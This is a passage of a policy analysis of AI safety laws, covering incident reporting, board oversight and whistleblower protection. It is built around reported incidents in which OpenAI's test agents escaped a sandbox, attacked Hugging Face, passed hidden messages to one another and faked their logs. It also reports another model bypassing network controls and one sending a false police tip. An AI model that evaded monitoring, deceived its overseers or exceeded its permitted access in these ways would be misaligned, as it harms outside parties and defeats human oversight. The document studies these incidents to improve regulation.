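A notice period would stop a developer from changing a rule at the moment it becomes inconvenient. If weaker terms took effect only 30 days after publication, OpenAI would have had to publish its "in conjunction with" condition by 6 January to rely on it on 5 February. Regulators, employees and critics could have objected while the release was still undecided. Changes that strengthen a framework could take effect at once. A determined company could still weaken its rules, and the notice period would barely delay a developer that plans its releases months ahead.

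A more ambitious remedy is to have someone else write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which a private expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies do not write the standards for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Both approaches address Ball's worry about slow, inexpert legislators. But Hadfield and Clark's proposal requires the government to define outcomes, which legislators found so hard to do for catastrophic risk. The private bodies would also compete for developers' business, and could do so by being lenient.

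Writing a standard safety framework is easier than requiring developers to use it. METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on the EU's Code, that any developer may copy but none has to use. Among the three states, only New York has an office whose rule-making power might allow it to require such a text.

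## What developers must report to government, and what stays unreported

To enforce a safety framework, an attorney general must first learn what happened inside the company. Under SB 53, most of that information comes from the developer, through public transparency reports, confidential summaries of risk from internal use of its models, and reports of critical safety incidents. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to them.

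### Who reads each report

| | Transparency report | Internal-use summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is due | Before or at a model's release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who sees it | Everyone | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable authority |
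| What the developer may leave out | Trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Anything it does not put in the summary | Anything beyond four basic items |
| What the recipient can do | Compare it with the framework and the company's other statements | Read it | Review it, and pass it to the governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government |

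A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, and let outside testers examine it, before it has to publish the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the company also has no duty to update its risk assessment if it discovers a new danger after release.

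The confidential summaries are meant to cover models that only the developer's own staff use. But the developer has to send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, and the act sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a rule gives a developer a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. The act also does not require the office to review the summaries, and the clause that lets officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government does not mention the summaries.

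An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and officials may redact trade secrets before sharing the reports with legislators. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. Because there are so few developers, the office will find it hard to include useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

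### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 9 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face's live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside a closed test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

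In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that revealed more. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

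Hugging Face, the victim, found this attack before the developer did. It could have reported the attack through the state's Cal OES portal, which also takes reports from the public. However, the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a victim can rarely answer it without knowing what happened inside the developer.

### Applying California's definition

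At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, and there is no report that anyone took the weights.
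- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents' conduct resembled two of the routes to catastrophe listed in the act, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the attack came nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.

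The remaining kind, which requires no injury, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but the logs did not become public until about two weeks after Snow spoke.

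The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only if the test was designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. It probably does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, which was measuring whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

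The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena note that the attack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions. But hundreds of agents attacked a real company without supervision, and some falsified the records their developer would have used to discover this. That is evidence that control could also fail when more is at stake. The state's conclusion was reasonable given what the public knew in early August, but it is more doubtful now.

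To decide whether it must report, the developer first has to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen, often before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to produce that information. Even if the attack had qualified for reporting, OpenAI could have met its duty with the four basic items, which would have given officials less information than its public statement did.

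### The same attack under the other laws

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the result would probably have been the same there. Neither law's reporting duty was in force in July. From January 2027, both states will require reports within 72 hours, but this shorter deadline will apply only to incidents that meet the definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the states' definition.

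The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
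- a breach of fundamental rights obligations under EU law;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than the American one in most respects. A death counts even if the developer never lost control of the model or its weights, serious property damage can count even when it is well below $1 billion, and an indirect cause is enough. Yet the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside this definition too, as Fischer and Presta explain. The best argument for including it is that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but that guidance is not binding.

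It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. No court has ruled on that reading.

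OpenAI told the Commission about the attack anyway, and Anthropic reported that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had done so before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged these accounts insufficient and asked both companies for more information. If their answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the models itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power under SB 53, so a wider definition alone would not let it obtain what the AI Office can.

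### Proposals to widen reporting

In August, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, and such conduct would count even if nobody were injured. But the passage concerns monitoring, so legislators would still have to add a duty to report what developers find.

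Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He said the bill gave the state several ways to become involved, but gave few other details. Its yearly outside audits might have uncovered weak test environments, but they could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks. Late amendments to SB 53 in 2025 limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without that change, developers might have had to report a loss of control that injured nobody.

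On 18 September, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It asked state agencies to consider extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. It also included proposals on outside verifiers and a shutdown mechanism. The agencies worked with four outside experts, and Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November. These would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations do not change the law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December.

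*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.), the Carnegie Endowment's November report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise says that California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also says the state should decide early how to sort incoming reports, since that choice will shape how officials manage risks for years.

Federal agencies have gone further in defining the problem, though only in voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this guidance, which three agencies published in October. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The Hugging Face attack would very probably count, and so would a case in which an Anthropic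 model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. A White House task force has also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it has put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

California could use the federal work, because SB 53 lets the state designate federal guidance that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer that chose to follow the designated guidance would then break state law by departing from it. But following it would be optional, so designation would have little effect on a company that preferred California's narrower definition.

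### How much to report

With a narrow definition of a reportable event, officials learn about many events late or by accident. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its AI agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when a newspaper asked. Such warnings are most useful before anyone has been hurt, when officials can still ask whether several developers are making the same mistake.

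A very wide definition of a reportable incident could make such warnings hard to find. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had entered another organisation's live systems. Suppose a law required a report whenever a model broke an instruction, and models did so in one run in a hundred. Anthropic would then have had to file about 1,400 reports from that review, and officials would have had to find the three that mattered. California's Office of Emergency Services made a similar argument, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But this doesn't justify setting the threshold so high that an attack by 700 agents goes unreported.

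The reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. A report may describe what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguard fell short, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use those details. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company cannot miss the deadline if it never searches its logs.

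Shortening the reporting deadline does not solve the problem of late detection. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 48-hour limit might have saved a few days, but most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed, would address that delay more directly. So would a requirement to keep the records that investigators need, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends.

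Arnold and Llerena would match the reporting burden to the seriousness of the event. A developer would send brief reports on a wide range of events that reveal something unexpected, a dangerous new ability or a failure of security, and detailed reports on far fewer. They think developers could report many events, including the Hugging Face attack, more slowly so that staff can deal with the problem first. A developer could still meet California's proposed 48-hour deadline by sending a short notice in that time and a full account later. An agency with rulemaking power could also stop requiring reports on a category of event once it had become familiar. New York's new office may be able to do some of this, whereas California would need a new law for each change.

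Even a broad reporting duty on frontier developers would miss incidents involving other companies' models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The state laws do not require someone running such a model on their own machine to report incidents, so Matias and Zhang call for reporting that does not depend on the large developers.

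### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. The federal guidance counts events as near misses if they created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and lets developers report them voluntarily. OpenAI's irregular activity in May might have qualified. Under current law, officials had no occasion to ask about OpenAI's test environment at the time. If OpenAI had reported the activity then, they could have asked roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though they might have done nothing.

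In American aviation, such reports go to a system that NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report close calls. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally does not use them to punish the people who wrote them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to be candid, and they report to a different agency from the one that punishes violations.

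The 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended incident reporting modelled partly on aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine systems from safety-critical industries to see how such a scheme might work in the United States, including how mandatory reporting of serious events can work alongside a voluntary channel. Combining the two for frontier AI would keep the legal duty to report events like the Hugging Face attack and give developers a safer way to report a model that nearly escaped its test environment.

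Anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation, because an expert could often guess which of a few developers had written a report. A reporting scheme would therefore have to rely more on protection from liability. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that take part in such a scheme, and GovAI would test them in pilots. However, a developer might report a serious breach as a near miss to escape a penalty. A legislature could reduce that risk by protecting only the contents of a prompt and honest report, and letting prosecutors use evidence they obtain elsewhere. It could also end the protection if the developer failed to fix the problem, so that a company could not stay protected by reporting the same failure every few months.

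## Boards, safety committees and compliance staff inside the developer

People inside the developer can act sooner than a government office, which receives an incident report only after something has happened. They can halt a dangerous test within the hour or hold back a model before anyone outside knows it exists. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe the internal governance practices behind its safety framework, but the company decides whether those practices let anyone refuse a release.

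### What makes the power to stop a model real

A head of safety who wants to delay a release by two weeks needs written authority to block it. That authority is of little use if product managers choose which test results the head of safety sees, if the team whose launch is at stake funds the testing, or if the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety next month for being difficult. Reporting directly to the board helps with all of these problems, as long as the directors have time to listen and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

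Christine Parker, who interviewed compliance managers for *The Open Corporation*, found that their influence depended on rank, direct access to the chief executive and the board, and independence from the managers they checked. Companies often took compliance seriously only after a scandal or enforcement action, and compliance managers used the prospect of another one to win arguments.

Many large companies divide responsibility for managing risk among three lines of defence. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies this structure to AI. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system, the second is a risk management department that checks the first, and the third is internal audit, which independently examines the work of both. At a frontier developer, the engineers who train and test a model would be the first line. The second line would assess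 whether the tests were good enough and whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Internal auditors would check whether the second line's reviews had ever changed a decision.

Internal auditors report to the board, so directors do not have to rely on management's account of the risk. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line on this ground. He also warns that it slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem may be the hardest in frontier AI, because few people can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was done well, and many of them work on the first line. Auditors also usually lack the power to stop the decisions they report on.

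### How three developers divide the decision

Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they are building AI to benefit humanity. Anthropic makes this promise in its certificate of incorporation and Google DeepMind makes it on its website, but neither promise establishes who can cancel a launch.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards that a model needs. The group has no veto, because the 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's top management approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The state can enforce a different document, the framework that OpenAI wrote for SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, that framework does not assign these judgements to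 the group. OpenAI could therefore apparently bypass the group without breaching the enforceable framework.

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees do not approve individual models. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made those decisions and shared them with the board and the trust. In 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder is hard to dismiss but also has a large financial stake in the company's success.

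Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no comparable trust or nonprofit above it. Under Google's February 2025 framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, councils made up of the company's own people, such as the AGI Safety Council, approve a plan for dealing with the risk. Alphabet's board sits above these councils and also oversees businesses ranging from advertising to self-driving cars.

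| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on a model's risk | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Top management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Who can overrule them | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Board, some of whose members the trust elects | Alphabet's management and board |

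Internal audit is the least visible part of these arrangements. Alphabet, as a listed company, has internal auditors who report to a committee of its board, but their work is mostly financial and legal. OpenAI promised two states it would set up an audit and risk committee of independent directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committee existed.

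### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any of these bodies. It controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive, and most of its members held no shares in the company. On 17 November, four of its six members removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, and Bret Taylor became its chair (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

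The board had legal authority but lacked most of what it needed to use it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors gave the public almost no reasons for dismissing the chief executive, so outsiders had no grounds to support them. Dismissal was also the most severe sanction they had, and they used it first. Ayres and Braithwaite described the same weakness in agencies that could only revoke a licence. A board that can delay one model can make a more believable threat than one that can only dismiss its chief executive.

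The episode is imperfect evidence about safety decisions. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that had documented a danger might have kept more support, but investors and employees would have had the same money at stake.

### The agreement with California and Delaware

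OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control and a 26 per cent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. In return for not objecting, they obtained promises that turned an internal committee into a legal commitment. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains these terms on safety:

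- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
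- Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all that board's meetings and see what its members see.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The nonprofit must warn the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Senior executives must also be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms, including that within a year at least two directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

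On paper, these terms supply most of what the 2023 board lacked. The power to go beyond the company's thresholds is especially important because the committee can use it without having to win an argument about what OpenAI's framework means. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. He said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. It had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

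The committee's independence remains doubtful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. His appointment met the deadline for a second separate director with about six weeks to spare, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*, but the other nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the corporation. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The nonprofit's grantmaking depends largely on its stake in the corporation, so a long delay to a major model could cost the nonprofit money.

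The contract that creates the approval right is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the right covers. The memorandum mentions halting a release, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, with no release under way. The committee also oversees "model development", so it could claim authority over such tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had proposed removing this kind of doubt by creating two bodies specifically for models used inside the company: a technical team to monitor the models and a board to supervise decisions about their use.

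### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and had the authority to stop the test. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to the company's technical report, which Not For Private Gain quotes. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the attack began. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the warning signs.

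After the attack, OpenAI immediately cut off its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It then paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also introduced a rule that could have changed the decision of 27 June. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof, which in June fell on anyone who wanted to stop, now falls on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about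 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, a large expense for a company to accept without a legal order.

Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they stopped the run about two hours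 late.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and abandoned training of that particular model. It also built a central control that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). This fixes the delay in carrying out an order, but someone still has to give it.

The September incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The safety case for this training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A second line that had tried to disprove this assumption might have found the gap before the model did. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually attack its containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from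 research to staff use, and another before public release. However, the company wrote only that its advisory group and board committee "may" review and oversee these judgements, so it could put a model through every stage without either body examining the evidence.

The pauses show that a developer's managers can stop expensive work quickly once they are convinced of a danger. They are much weaker evidence that a safety committee could make unwilling managers stop. OpenAI's August announcement did not mention the committee, and it came after Hugging Face had made the attack public and while governments were asking questions.

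### Internal teams under the White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed for xAI, have agreed to create something like the second line by the end of the year. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

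Each company must form its internal team by 31 December 2026, under deadlines the White House published on 3 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, so the team may start work before it has standards to check them against. The commitment on boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, as quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

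A company could meet the deadlines without settling whether the team can stop a model, whom it reports to or who can dismiss its members. It could simply rename a group of staff who already report to the head of product. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are also voluntary. The board committee is probably more valuable than the team, because directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim later that they did not know. This matters particularly for Google, whose framework leaves the main safety decisions to internal councils.

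### Whether insiders need someone outside

The best argument for relying on insiders is that nobody else is fast or informed enough. No regulator could have spotted the September breach within 15 minutes or known which other training runs had the same gap. California sued over the July attack four months after it happened. Kolter's committee could delay a model by asking for more data, without going to court or exposing trade secrets.

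But speed helps only if the insiders want to stop. No internal body at a frontier developer is publicly known to have held back a major model against management's sustained opposition. Kolter met no resistance, OpenAI's managers announced the 2026 pauses as their own decisions, and the directors who opposed their chief executive lost within a week. California's Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the decision to resume testing on 7 July is consistent with it.

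Christiano (2026), a member of the committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Outsiders can affect a developer's safety decisions without making them. Under the reporting duty that Braithwaite proposed for heads of compliance, managers who overruled a head of safety would have to be ready to defend their choice to an official. California could try a milder version at OpenAI without a new law, by asking at the quarterly meetings for a list of every request to delay or stop a model and the outcome of each. The list should include informal requests, because most of the delays Kolter described began with a question rather than a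 formal demand. However, committee members might ask fewer questions if they knew an attorney general would read them.

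## Employees who report wrongdoing

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had described the missing safeguards in the model's system card. Users can't tell from using a model whether its developer skipped a promised evaluation. The developer's staff know which version of the model the testers examined, how long the testers had and whether anyone read the results. US state officials have no routine way to learn this except from the developer or someone who works there.

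### How a report travels under SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition clearly includes a scientist who tests models for biological danger and excludes a recruiter, but it does not settle cases in between, such as a network engineer who spends one day a week guarding model weights.

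To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

The text of the act that AGORA reproduces does not support a report by San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, that the act mostly protects warnings about harm that has already happened. The definitions that mention injuries determine which jobs make someone a covered employee, and they do not limit what that employee may report. The main obstacle to protection is the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If one of the OpenAI responders who saw suspicious activity on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, had gone to the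 Attorney General, that person would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents could contribute to harm on this scale, unless the test also broke the act. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, warns that companies look for such qualifications and argue in court for narrow readings of them.

A covered employee can take the report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin points out that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, the public, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' incident reports.

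Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough to report through this channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to message someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors can then hear about a problem that a middle manager would have kept from them, though possibly months after the model's release. On a testing team of six, the details of a report may also reveal who wrote it.

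If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but Luskin notes that the act does not specify back pay or damages, or stop companies from requiring private arbitration.

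### An engineer who sees a skipped evaluation

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer prepares finished models for release. In its framework, the company promises to test the final version of every model for biological capabilities. She notices in the release log that the testers examined only an earlier version. The company then publishes a transparency report stating that it followed its framework.

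She is probably not a covered employee, because her job is to package models, not to assess their risks. If her duties include confirming that the tests are complete, she could argue that she helps to manage risk, but she would have to report the problem before finding out whether a court agreed.

California law protects an employee who reports that her company has departed from its safety framework. SB 53 preserves the rights that all employees have under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of a suspected breach of state law. Departing from the framework breaches SB 53, and the company's transparency report may be a false statement. The employee does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

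However, a vague framework would weaken protection for employees like her, who are best placed to notice that it is not working. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, she might have no breach to report. If she still believed the model was dangerous, SB 53 would protect her for reporting a danger that broke no rule only if she were a covered employee. Luskin points to another possible claim, because California courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

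The general law protects an employee if she tells her manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a government agency. A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop her from going to the Attorney General. If she posts the company's release log online, these laws do not protect her, and the company could dismiss and sue her.

SB 53 requires companies to provide the anonymous reporting channel and its monthly updates only to covered employees. Anyone else can use the channel only if the company chooses to let them.

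If the company dismisses an employee after she reports wrongdoing, she can sue under the general law, which puts the same burden of proof on the company and also lets the court award legal fees. But she has to find a lawyer and show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and her manager may say that her work had been getting worse for months.

A contractor doing the same job would be much worse off, because legislators removed contractors from SB 53 and section 1102.5 covers employees. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch suggested in Transformer that a good lawyer might still get some contractors covered under the act.

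### Illinois, New York, Europe and the bill in Congress

Illinois closes part of this gap. SB 315 protects covered employees and also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Companies must notify every employee of their rights (McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*). But the whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before the framework duty. An engineer who reports a skipped evaluation during 2027 therefore cannot claim a breach of that duty, though a false statement about the evaluation could be a violation.

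An engineer in New York may have broader rights to report danger than one in California, even though New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state's existing law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", the San Francisco Public Press reports. The danger does not have to reach 50 casualties, and the employee does not have to work on safety. The outlet found similarly broad protection in federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which also cover contractors.

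The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 has protected people who report breaches of the Act. In the U.S., Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers.

| | California (SB 53 and general law) | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
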